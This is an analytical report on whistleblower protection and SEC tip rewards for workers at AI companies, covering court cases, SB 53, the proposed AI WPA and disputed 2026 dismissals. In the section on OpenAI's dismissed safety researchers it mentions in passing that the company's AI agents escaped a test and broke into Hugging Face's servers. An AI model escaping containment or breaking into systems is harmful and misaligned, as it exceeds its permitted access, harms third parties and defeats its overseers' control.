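The Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that a whistleblower suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not also have to prove retaliatory intent, meaning that the employer acted out of hostility to the report. Employers have sometimes argued that whistleblowers must prove this.

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports were independent. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to make the reports more favorable. UBS dismissed him in early 2012, soon after giving him a strong review. A federal jury found for him, and the trial court awarded about $900,000 plus about $1.8 million in legal fees. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury it must find retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held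 that the statute requires no separate proof of hostility, because the contributing-factor test and the employer's chance to rebut already address intent.

*Murray* matters because a manager can punish a whistleblower without holding a grudge. The evaluator's manager might like her but sincerely believe that the team can no longer speak freely around someone who went to the state. If the company dismissed her for that reason, her report contributed to the decision, and the manager's good will would not be a defense.

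The AI WPA uses the same test, so federal courts would probably read it the same way. *Murray* does not bind California's courts on state law, but the California Supreme Court had already taken a similar approach in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), holding that workers suing under section 1102.5 do not have to show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext.

In February 2025 the appeals court again set aside the verdict for Murray, by two votes to one. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him, and the majority thought this let the jury find for Murray even if his report had made no actual difference. The court sent the case back for a new trial, 13 years after UBS dismissed him.

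### Telling the boss first

Many insiders will go to a manager before an agency, and some whistleblower laws do not protect them if they do. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC, and the company dismissed him shortly afterward. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which offers double back pay and lets workers sue directly in federal court. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC from retaliation, because the statute defines a whistleblower that way.

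Somers could have brought a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects internal reports, but he missed its 180-day deadline for complaining to the Labor Department. The decision gives anyone who suspects a securities violation a good reason to write to the SEC before telling their boss, or at least on the same day.

That result is awkward for companies, which lose the chance to fix a problem quietly. It would be worse for training runs, because management can stop one the same afternoon, while an agency may need months. SB 53 and the AI WPA both avoid the problem by protecting reports to managers. If Congress later copied Dodd-Frank's rewards into an AI law, it would need to leave out Dodd-Frank's definition of a whistleblower.

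### What a court can award

SB 53 gives the worker better help early in a case, and the AI WPA would pay much more at the end.

| | SB 53 (in force) | AI WPA (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | State court | Labor Department, then federal court if there is no final decision within 180 days |
| Deadline | None stated; probably three years under California's general rules | For a lawsuit, six years after the retaliation or three after discovery, with a limit of ten; possibly 90 days for the first complaint |
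| Worker's burden | Report was a contributing factor, by a preponderance of the evidence | Same |
| Employer's burden | Would have acted anyway, by clear and convincing evidence | Same |
| Reinstatement | Not listed as a final remedy, though an injunction could order it | Yes, with seniority |
| Back pay | Not listed | Double, with interest |
| Other damages | Not listed | Yes |
| Legal fees | Court may award them | Yes |
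| Interim orders | Yes, if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law | Possibly, after a Labor Department investigation |
| Civil penalties for retaliation | None | None |

Lawyers disagree about the blanks in the SB 53 column. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's summary for employers, says covered employees may seek damages for any harm they suffer. Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, who represent whistleblowers, object in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the law does not explicitly authorize compensation for economic harm or emotional distress.

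Ronickher and Rothberg are right about the text, but the practical gap is smaller than it looks because SB 53 leaves other state remedies available. A worker who reports a legal violation can claim damages under section 1102.5, plus a civil penalty of up to $10,000. The gap is widest for a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, the one kind of report that only SB 53 protects. That employee could still bring a general claim for wrongful dismissal against public policy and ask the court to treat SB 53 as the source of the policy, but no court has yet decided whether this works.

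SB 53's best feature is that the evaluator can ask a court for an interim order restoring her job while the case continues. The judge must consider how her treatment might deter colleagues from reporting, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If the court granted the order within two weeks of her dismissal on day 79, she would be back at work with about three weeks of the training run left.

Gitau and colleagues criticize the AI WPA for having no equivalent. The airline procedures that the bill borrows do let the Labor Department order reinstatement before a final decision, once an investigation finds reasonable cause. But an investigation can take much longer than a training run, and federal judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce these preliminary orders.

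Neither law fines a company for retaliation. SB 53's $1 million penalties are for breaches of its transparency rules. Gitau and colleagues would add a penalty to the AI WPA of up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They also want prison terms for individuals who knowingly retaliate. Federal law already allows up to ten years in prison for retaliating against someone who gives law enforcement truthful information about a federal offense, but hiding a training run usually isn't one.

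### Whether shares count as pay

The AI WPA's double back pay would be generous for most workers. But AI companies provide a large share of pay as equity, and the bill does not specify whether back pay includes it.

Suppose the evaluator earned the Anthropic median of $557,000 a year, with $277,000 in salary and $280,000 in newly vesting shares, and her case takes two years. The table leaves out interest and changes in the share price, and assumes the court subtracts what she earned elsewhere, as courts normally do.

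| | Actual loss over two years | Double back pay if shares count | Double back pay if only salary counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds no other job | $1,114,000 | $2,228,000 | $1,108,000 |
| She finds a job with the same salary and no shares | $560,000 | $1,120,000 | $0 |

If back pay covers only salary, doubling it roughly makes up for the missing shares in the first case, so the worker recovers only what she lost. In the second case she gets no back pay, although she has lost $560,000. She would have to claim the shares as ordinary damages, which the bill allows but does not double.

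Gitau and colleagues think the AI WPA probably covers shares, both those a worker has already earned and those that would have vested later. But they describe the case law as thin and contested, and some courts have treated the value of such shares as speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California appeals court held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues recommend that Congress settle the matter by listing equity in the definition of back pay.

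Even under a clear rule, a court would still have to choose a price for the shares. A private company's shares have no daily market value, so a court might use the price at the date of dismissal, at the last tender offer or at the date of judgment. If the share price tripled during the two years, the evaluator's missing shares would be worth $1,680,000 by the end instead of $560,000. A company whose value is rising quickly gains if the court uses an early, lower price. It also gains from delay, unless the court uses the price on the date of judgment.

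These sums are small for the employer. Gitau and colleagues compare a $600,000 payout with a company's $6 billion annual spending on stock compensation, which is ten thousand times larger. Such an award could fully compensate the worker, but it would hardly deter a company that expected to gain months on its rivals by keeping a training run secret. The publicity of a trial might deter it more.

### Visas, references and outside evaluators

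Many people who train frontier models are in the United States on H-1B visas, which depend on an employer's sponsorship. A worker who loses such a job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, but the AI WPA requires a 180-day wait before a lawsuit. Back pay at the end of a case cannot restore years of progress toward permanent residence.

Gitau and colleagues propose that withdrawing a visa petition in response to a report should count as retaliation, and that workers who make a credible showing should get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending. Workers would not have to win their complaint first, since relief would then come too late. The proposal might encourage some weak complaints from people about to lose their visas anyway, though the requirement to document the report should limit this.

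Blacklisting is harder to remedy. The AI WPA forbids an employer to blacklist a whistleblower, but few other companies do this work, and a rival can decline to hire a well-known whistleblower even if the old employer never contacts it. The worker would have to prove that the former employer caused the refusal. Reinstatement is supposed to solve this, but few people will want to return to an employer they have just fought in court, and the employer can give a returning evaluator little work.

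Back pay might give the staff of an outside testing firm nothing, because an evaluator who loses access to a developer's models often keeps the same salary. An order restoring access would be more useful, but neither SB 53 nor the AI WPA provides one against a developer that doesn't employ the evaluator. Gitau and colleagues would extend the ban on retaliation to any company that can influence the evaluator's work under a written contract.

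### The disputed dismissals of 2026

Several recent disputes show why the definition of a protected report matters. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he alleges that a co-founder abruptly dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. The companies did not immediately comment.

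SB 53 was not yet in force, so Kim relies on older California law, which protects a worker's report only if it concerns something unlawful. His complaint alleges that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. He would have to persuade a court that he had a reasonable belief about violations of law, not just a general worry about danger.

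In early January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* and other outlets relied on a *Wall Street Journal* report. Futurism's Frank Landymore wrote that she had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI says she discriminated against a male employee, which she calls "absolutely false". TechSpot reported that OpenAI denied her views on the plan had anything to do with the dismissal.

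To win as a whistleblower, Beiermeister would need to show that she had reported what she reasonably believed to be a violation of law, perhaps one protecting minors. Objecting to a product on grounds of taste, or even users' well-being, would not qualify. If she also showed that her objection contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed her for discrimination even without it. The colleague's complaint, its date and the company's handling of similar complaints would then matter a great deal.

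Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, in work that involved an outside organization that evaluates AI models (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, 2026). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

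The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

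*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three authors who help AI whistleblowers and take the researchers' side, gives more detail. In it, Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of a technical error, and reported it within minutes. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations.

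The researchers had criticized OpenAI publicly in September. Korbak posted that he was glad to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what the company did. This supports OpenAI's claim that it did not dismiss them for their opinions, but a company can tolerate public criticism and still object when employees give specific facts to an evaluator.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, withheld judgment on the dismissals but noted that California protects reports made to the government or inside the company, not to private groups or the press. He thinks disclosures to outside safety organizations probably should not be protected. Representative Greg Casar said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Both may be right, because the law does not cover everyone who would ordinarily be called a whistleblower.

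To win under SB 53 or section 1102.5, each researcher would have to identify a protected report, such as a warning to a manager that the company was breaking its own safety framework, and show that it contributed to the dismissal. Conversations with METR would not be enough. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed the researcher for sharing information even without the protected report. It could use its written policies, records of what each person shared and evidence that it had dismissed others for similar breaches. The researchers could answer with any permission they had to share the information, or with examples of colleagues who shared the same kind of material and kept their jobs.

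OpenAI's point about trust could help either side. A company may dismiss someone it no longer trusts with confidential files, but if it lost that trust because of a protected report, *Murray*'s reasoning suggests that the lost trust is evidence for the worker. If the worker made no protected report, these laws don't require OpenAI to prove anything.

A worker's protection can therefore depend more on who receives the information than on what it is. In the week of the dismissals, California's Attorney General served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over cybersecurity incidents and the risks of its models. An employee who gave that office evidence of a violation would have had protection that a report to METR does not provide, although METR might well have understood the evidence better.

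### Whether protection changes what people do

The evaluator's decision depends partly on her chance of winning. Ignoring damages other than back pay, she would break even on the two years without work if she had a 50 percent chance of winning double back pay that includes shares. If back pay covers only salary, she would be $6,000 short even if she were certain to win.

Workers have rarely won at the Labor Department, where AI WPA cases would start. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Whistleblowers won 3.6 percent of cases at the first stage and 6.5 percent of appeals. Moberly found that officials had read the law's protections narrowly and sometimes misapplied them. In the department's more recent figures, it still found for the worker in only a few percent of closed cases, though settlements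 were much more common.

These rates probably understate what a worker with a good case can expect, since employers have reason to settle the strongest claims and some complaints have no merit. The early cases also included many that failed because the employer was a private subsidiary, a gap Congress later closed. But the AI WPA requires that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger, which would give officials a new legal ground for dismissing a complaint before they consider why the company acted.

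The best evidence that the cost of retaliation affects reporting comes from outside AI. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compares workplace-safety complaints to the federal government as unemployment benefits changed in some American states and not in others. Higher benefits make it less costly to lose a job, whether or not the dismissal was lawful, and employees complained more when benefits rose.

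The study's design is good because states do not usually raise unemployment benefits to attract safety complaints, though a weak local economy could affect both benefits and complaints. The study measures the effect of money that arrives soon after a dismissal, not of a legal right that a worker might enforce years later. That difference may help explain why Dyck and colleagues found no effect from Sarbanes-Oxley's protections. It also favors SB 53's interim orders over the AI WPA's larger but later awards.

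The effect probably runs in the same direction at AI companies, but unemployment insurance itself would do little there. California has long capped the benefit at $450 a week, about 4 percent of the evaluator's pay. An interim order that restored her salary and let her shares keep vesting would be worth about $10,700 a week.

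## How the SEC pays for tips, and what the program has achieved

A retaliation case can at best restore what a whistleblower lost. The SEC also gives whistleblowers a share of the money it collects because of their tips, whether or not an employer punished them. Members of Congress have used the same design in a bill on illegal exports of AI chips. The SEC's program already covers some lies about AI training, but only those that deceive investors.

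### Why Congress created the program

Before 2010 the SEC could pay only for tips about insider trading, and no more than 10 percent of the civil penalty. Finch McCranie's *SEC “Bounties” for Whistleblowers* reproduces the law that set these limits. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2010 that the agency had paid five people a total of $159,537 in about 20 years.

For part of that time, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos was telling the SEC that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud. He first wrote in 2000, but the SEC had not uncovered the fraud when Madoff confessed in December 2008. Congress responded by creating the present program in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The program would have offered Markopolos a large reward, but he was already sending tips without one, and a reward can't fix the SEC's failure to follow them up properly.

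### What a tipster has to do

The U.S. Code requires the SEC to pay whistleblowers who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million. The awards in a case must total 10 to 30 percent of the money collected.

The tipster must be a person, not a company, but doesn't have to be an employee. A technician at a cloud provider could claim an award for reporting a customer, as could an outside evaluator, but the cloud provider itself could not.

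Tipsters usually submit Form TCR ("tip, complaint or referral"), online or on paper, and declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true as far as they know. Telling only a journalist or a senator does not qualify a tipster for an award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists failing to send the information to the SEC itself among the common reasons for denying one.

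People who want to submit a tip anonymously must use a lawyer, who checks their identity, keeps a signed copy of the form and sends the tip without their name. Anonymous whistleblowers must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays them. The SEC must keep information that could reveal a whistleblower's identity confidential, but it may have to disclose it to the defendant in a public case and may share it with certain other authorities.

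Original information comes from the tipster's own knowledge or analysis and is new to the SEC. Analysis of public material can qualify if it reveals something that is not generally known. Someone who has never worked in AI might therefore earn an award by using electricity records to prove that a company could not have carried out the training run it described to investors.

A tip counts as voluntary only if it arrives before the authorities ask the tipster about the subject. Under the SEC's rules, this includes questions from Congress, other federal authorities and state attorneys general as well as the SEC's own. An engineer who writes to the SEC only after California's Attorney General has asked them about a training run is usually too late. A subpoena to the company does not by itself disqualify an employee whom the authorities have not approached.

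The $1 million floor excludes many cases. Foot Locker's $148,000 settlement over its separation agreements, for example, was too small to earn anyone an award by itself. If a case passes the floor, the SEC can also pay a share of what certain other authorities collect using the same information, including the Justice Department and state attorneys general in criminal cases. It cannot pay a share of civil penalties under SB 53.

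### Limits on compliance and audit staff

People whose job is to find violations have a harder time getting awards. The rules generally exclude information that compliance and internal audit staff learn through their work, and information that officers and directors receive through the company's reporting channels. They also exclude what staff learn at a firm the company has hired to investigate possible violations, and much of what the company's outside accountants learn. Without these limits, an auditor could earn more by reporting a problem to the SEC than by getting the company to fix it.

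These people can still qualify if they reasonably believe that a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. Otherwise, they must wait 120 days after telling a suitable person inside the company, such as their supervisor or the chief legal officer, or 120 days after learning of the violation if such a person already knew.

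A compliance officer who reported the 116-day training run internally on its first day would have to wait until day 121, five days after the run ended, to use the last exception. The officer could write to the SEC earlier, but might lose the award.

Safety evaluators might be excluded from awards as compliance staff. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon is not obviously compliance work, but checking whether the company followed its published safety framework may be. Evaluators are the employees SB 53 best protects against dismissal, but they could have a weaker claim to an award than cluster engineers, whom the law mostly leaves out. The independent auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could also be excluded.

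### How the SEC sets the percentage

Within the 10 to 30 percent range, the SEC raises an award if the information was important, if the tipster helped investigators, or if the case serves a particular law enforcement interest, such as stopping a fraud in progress. Reporting the problem inside the company first can also increase the award.

If an insider reports internally first and then writes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the tip as having arrived on the day of the internal report. The insider can also get credit for violations that the company uncovers because of that report and then discloses to the SEC. But because of *Digital Realty*, an insider who also wants Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation should write to the SEC on the same day as the internal report.

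The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower unreasonably delayed reporting, was involved in the wrongdoing or interfered with the company's own reporting system. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay, four for involvement and none for interference. A whistleblower convicted of a crime related to the case gets no award, and submitting a tip does not give immunity from prosecution.

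Since December 2020, the SEC has used a simpler rule for smaller cases, adopted in its *Whistleblower Program Rules* (2020). If the highest possible award is $5 million or less, which corresponds to collections of up to about $16.7 million, the SEC presumes that the whistleblower should get the full 30 percent. The presumption doesn't apply if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably, took part in the wrongdoing or interfered with internal reporting, and the SEC can set it aside if the whistleblower gave only limited help.

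### One award from sanction to payment

Suppose a privately held AI company raises money by telling investors that it trained its new model from scratch with 2 × 10^26 operations. In fact, it adapted another developer's model with a small fraction of that compute. A training engineer starts the investigation by sending the SEC the cluster's records, and a finance manager later supplies the bills for rented chips. Two years after the engineer's tip, the company agrees to a $40 million settlement, with $30 million for improper gains and interest and $10 million as a penalty.

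1. The SEC publishes a notice of the case, and the two insiders have 90 days to apply for an award. They must watch for the notice themselves, or have a lawyer do so.
2. SEC staff check the applications against the investigators' records. The company has paid $36 million so far, so the maximum award is $10.8 million and the 30 percent presumption does not apply.
3. The staff recommend 25 percent in total, with 20 percent for the engineer, whose tip came first and mattered more, and 5 percent for the finance manager. That makes $7.2 million and $1.8 million.
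4. Either insider may contest the recommendation within 60 days. The SEC's commissioners then issue a final order. An applicant who gets nothing can appeal to a federal court within 30 days, but nobody can appeal over the amount if the total is within the legal range.
5. The SEC pays the awards. If it later collects the missing $4 million, the engineer gets another $800,000 and the finance manager another $200,000.

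The engineer's lawyer may well take a third of the award, which would leave the engineer $4.8 million before tax. If the company had gone bankrupt before paying anything, both insiders would have received nothing. In September 2025 the SEC granted an award to a whistleblower who had identified key witnesses and documents, but paid nothing because it had not collected any money.

The SEC pays awards from its Investor Protection Fund, not from the money it returns to investors. The fund receives sanctions that the SEC does not distribute to victims. It generally stops receiving new sanctions when its balance exceeds $300 million, and the SEC is not allowed to consider the balance when it sets an award. The fund held $318.5 million at the end of fiscal 2025. During that year the SEC paid whistleblowers $170.2 million, nearly three times what it newly awarded, because much of the money was for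 awards from earlier years.

### What the program pays now

The SEC made its largest award, $279 million to one whistleblower, in May 2023. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it arose from a bribery settlement with the telecommunications company Ericsson. The award helped bring the fiscal 2023 total to nearly $600 million, the highest in the program's history. Awards then fell sharply and have only partly recovered.

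| Fiscal year | People awarded | Total awarded | Average per person | Enforcement actions filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million | 348 |

The totals for 2024 and 2025 come from the SEC's annual reports. The 2026 totals come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak 2026), an account by a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Smoak sees strong support for the program inside the SEC but thinks the agency still tends to be stingy with awards.

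Awards are distributed very unevenly, which the averages don't show. According to Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, the SEC had awarded $88 million to 25 people in the fiscal year by August 10, 2026, and nearly 90 percent of the money went to three of them. The other 22 received about $400,000 each on average. Fourteen people received less than $500,000, which is below a year's pay for the median Anthropic engineer. At the other end, WFTV's *Whistleblower’s tip leads to $20M SEC award in Florida case* (2026) reported an award of nearly $20 million for a tip about alleged market manipulation.

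Most tips earn nothing. In fiscal 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips and gave awards to 48 people, or fewer than one for every 500 tips. That ratio understates a tipster's chances, because most awards are for tips made years earlier, when the SEC received far fewer. But even compared with the roughly 5,300 tips it received in fiscal 2018, 48 awards would be only around 0.9 percent.

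Two people sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips, or 44 percent, and more than 14,000 of the 24,980 tips in 2024. Excluding their tips, the number rose from about 11,000 in 2024 to 15,000 in 2025, an increase of more than a third, while the official total rose by only about 8 percent. Serious interest in the program may therefore be growing faster than the official total, though nobody outside the SEC can tell how many of the other 15,000 tips were any good.

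Waiting times are harder to establish because the 2025 report gives no average. Ericsson settled in December 2019, so if the *Journal* was right, the whistleblower waited about three and a half years after that, in addition to the time the investigation took. *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026), from Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents employees, links slow decisions to a 17 percent cut in staff. It puts probable awards still pending at between $218 million and $654 million. Those figures are 10 and 30 percent of the same $2.18 billion, so the range comes from the SEC's discretion over percentages.

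### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Awards made up about 15.6 percent of the SEC's final decisions on whistleblower claims in 2025, down from 34.5 percent in 2024 (Sadoudi (2026), in *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*). The SEC denied awards to 275 people in 2025. Some of the drop could reflect the SEC clearing out weak claims, since it also issued 198 preliminary decisions under a summary procedure for straightforward denials. The SEC does not publish enough about individual claims for outsiders to tell whether it does.

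The new fiscal year began no better, with the SEC rejecting all 24 claims it decided between October and December 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. But comparing Wang's August figures with the final ones shows that the SEC made 40 of the previous fiscal year's 65 awards, worth about $70 million, in the last seven weeks of that year. So whistleblowers with pending claims can hardly predict when they will be paid.

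The larger problem for future whistleblowers is that the SEC is bringing fewer cases. It filed nearly 22 percent fewer enforcement actions in fiscal 2025 than the year before (Financial Planning, *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul*), and another 24 percent fewer in 2026. In its latest year, the SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion, but a court treated $235 million of that as already paid in another case (SEC 2026). Even if whistleblowers had contributed to all of the remaining $860 million, the SEC collected it in full, and awards were set at 30 percent, they would total only $258 million. Money that other authorities collect could add to that.

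The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that sanctions are not the best measure of enforcement, and that the agency now concentrates on more serious misconduct. That may be good for investors, but an insider's award depends on whether the agency brings a case, and Congress cannot control the number of cases by promising insiders a generous percentage of the sanctions.

### Whether paying for tips reduces fraud

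The best evidence of deterrence comes from Philip Berger and Heemin Lee's *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Dodd-Frank applied to the whole country at once, so comparing fraud before and after 2010 would mix the law's effect with the effect of the financial crisis. Berger and Lee therefore looked for companies whose employees already had a chance of a reward before Dodd-Frank. Some states have False Claims Acts, which let a private person sue over fraud against the state and keep part of the recovery. If such a state's pension fund owned a company's shares, accounting fraud at the company could cheat the state, and an employee might be able to sue.

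Dodd-Frank therefore changed less for those companies than for the rest. Berger and Lee compared how the two groups changed after the law and estimated that the newly exposed companies became 12 to 22 percent less likely to commit accounting fraud relative to the others. If 5 in 100 of them would otherwise have committed fraud, about 4 would still have done so.

The estimate is plausible, but it combines the effects of awards, stronger protection against retaliation and publicity around the new program. It also measures only how much more one group improved than the other, so it would miss any improvement common to both groups. Some fraud stays hidden, so any study of this kind has to infer part of it from companies' published accounts. AI companies don't publish comparable records of their training runs, which would make a similar study of them very difficult.

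Whistleblowers may also help after an investigation starts. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared federal cases from 1978 to 2012 with and without an employee whistleblower. Whistleblower involvement was associated with penalties about $93 million higher for companies and $56 million higher for their employees, and with prison sentences about 27 months longer for executives. Regulators also began proceedings sooner in these cases.

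Those differences are large enough to make insiders' help worth seeking, but whistleblowers may come forward more often when a fraud is unusually big or the evidence unusually clear. Such cases would bring heavier penalties even without a whistleblower, and statistical controls can remove only part of this effect. Almost all the cases also began before the SEC paid its first Dodd-Frank award in 2012, so the study measures how much insiders help investigators but can't show whether money brought more of them forward.

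In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel described workplace misconduct to more than 2,000 American employees and asked how likely they were to report it. They varied whether the law offered rewards or protection from retaliation, and whether it imposed a duty to report or penalties for silence. When employees found the misconduct morally offensive, a reward added little and could even reduce their willingness to report, apparently because payment made a moral act look like a transaction. When they found it less offensive, money mattered more, and a large reward worked better than a small one.

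An employee who learns that a model can help make a biological weapon probably doesn't need a payment to see why it should be reported. Failing to declare a training run is more like a paperwork offense, so Feldman and Lobel's results suggest that a large reward could matter a good deal there. But their participants answered questions about imaginary employers, with no career at risk. Real employees may be braver or more cautious than those answers suggest, and people who work on dangerous technology may see an undeclared run as a serious moral wrong.

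Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed a high share of health-care frauds, which also suggests that money helps. Together, the four studies are fairly good evidence that large awards bring out more information about financial misconduct, but weaker evidence on how large an award has to be.

### The objections to paying

Critics worried from the start that rewards would attract false tips. The SEC does get a great many poor tips, but so far they seem to come disproportionately from a few people. Knowingly lying to the SEC disqualifies a whistleblower from an award and can be a crime. The SEC may also permanently bar people from claiming awards if they file three or more frivolous claims, as it did to five people in 2025. They can still send tips, though, which staff have to sort through. Phillips & Cohen's *SEC announces 2025 enforcement results* reports that the SEC received a record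 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals that year. About half were whistleblower tips.

Companies also feared that employees would go straight to the government, leaving compliance departments to learn of problems from a subpoena. When the SEC (2011) adopted its rules, it rejected companies' requests to make internal reporting compulsory and instead encouraged it through higher awards and the 120-day rule. In its report for fiscal 2021, the SEC said that more than three quarters of the insiders who received awards had first raised the problem internally or knew that the responsible people were aware of it. This is reassuring, but it leaves out the thousands of tipsters who received nothing and may have behaved differently.

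Companies have something to lose if employees stop using internal channels. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used records from a large provider of company hotlines and found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. This may be because well-run companies are better at both encouraging reports and avoiding lawsuits, but the result doesn't support the idea that many hotline reports are a bad sign. The Supreme Court's decision in *Digital Realty* probably does more than awards to discourage purely internal reports.

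The best-supported objection to the program is that it pays slowly. A dismissed engineer needs rent money now, but the SEC may not pay until five or more years after the tip. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's results on unemployment benefits suggest that getting money quickly matters even when the sums are modest. In 2025 Senators Grassley and Elizabeth Warren proposed requiring the SEC to make an initial decision on most claims within a year of the application deadline. This requirement would help, but only if the SEC had enough staff to meet it.

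Lawyers and repeat players may also capture much of the benefit. In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), law professor Alexander Platt used records obtained under freedom of information law and found that a disproportionate share of award money went to clients of a small group of experienced lawyers, some of them former SEC officials. He argues that the agency has in effect handed much of the work of sorting tips to private lawyers whom it barely supervises.

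Some of this concentration is probably useful. A lawyer who works for a share of the award has a strong incentive to turn away weak cases and present strong ones clearly, but little incentive to take a case with important evidence and a small penalty. An ordinary engineer may also not know which law firms the SEC's staff take seriously. Outsiders have trouble checking for favoritism because the SEC redacts so much. The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (2026), issued in June, omits even the percentage awarded.

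### When hiding a training run deceives investors

An AI company can commit securities fraud even if its shares do not trade on an exchange, because the law also covers private funding rounds. Roughly, the SEC must show that the company made a false or misleading statement in connection with buying or selling securities, and that a reasonable investor would have considered the statement important. The SEC usually must also prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. Carelessness is enough for some false statements made to sell securities.

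The SEC has already brought such cases. In April 2025 it sued Albert Saniger, founder of the private shopping-app company Nate, alleging that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI made customers' purchases, when contract workers made most of them by hand. The company in the worked example, which lied about training its own model, could face a similar charge.

A private company may be unable to pay, though. In 2018, Elizabeth Holmes settled with the SEC over the blood-testing company Theranos, which had raised more than $700 million. She gave up shares and voting control and paid a $500,000 penalty, half the amount needed for an award. A large AI company with billions in cash would be a better prospect for a whistleblower than a failing startup.

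A company that lies about its training runs will often understate them to regulators but exaggerate them to investors, who tend to be impressed by large runs. It also has reason to describe a secret run to investors in a confidential presentation. If it tells investors the truth about a run and conceals it from a safety regulator, it has not deceived the people whom securities law protects.

Saying nothing to investors is usually safe as well. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that pure silence does not violate the main securities fraud rule's ban on misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A company that never mentions a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would probably not be liable, but if it tells investors that it has trained nothing above 10^26 operations, and therefore has no duties under state AI laws, it has made a false statement.

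The SEC would still have to show that the falsehood mattered to investors. Lawyers for a company worth hundreds of billions would point out that SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for it. The case would be stronger if the hidden run had put a large government contract at risk or if the model had caused a serious incident. If a listed company wrongly assured shareholders that it was following its safety framework, there could be a similar dispute over whether anyone bought shares because of that assurance.

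Employees can also be the deceived investors. In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a private maker of skin treatments, alleging that it bought back employees' shares at a low price without telling them that outside investors valued the company much more highly. An AI company that bought shares from its staff while hiding a secret model's success could face a similar claim, even if it said nothing false. This is because a company buying its own shares generally has to disclose important facts to the sellers. The claim against the company would be weaker if another investor bought the shares in a tender offer.

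## Adapting cash rewards to unreported training runs

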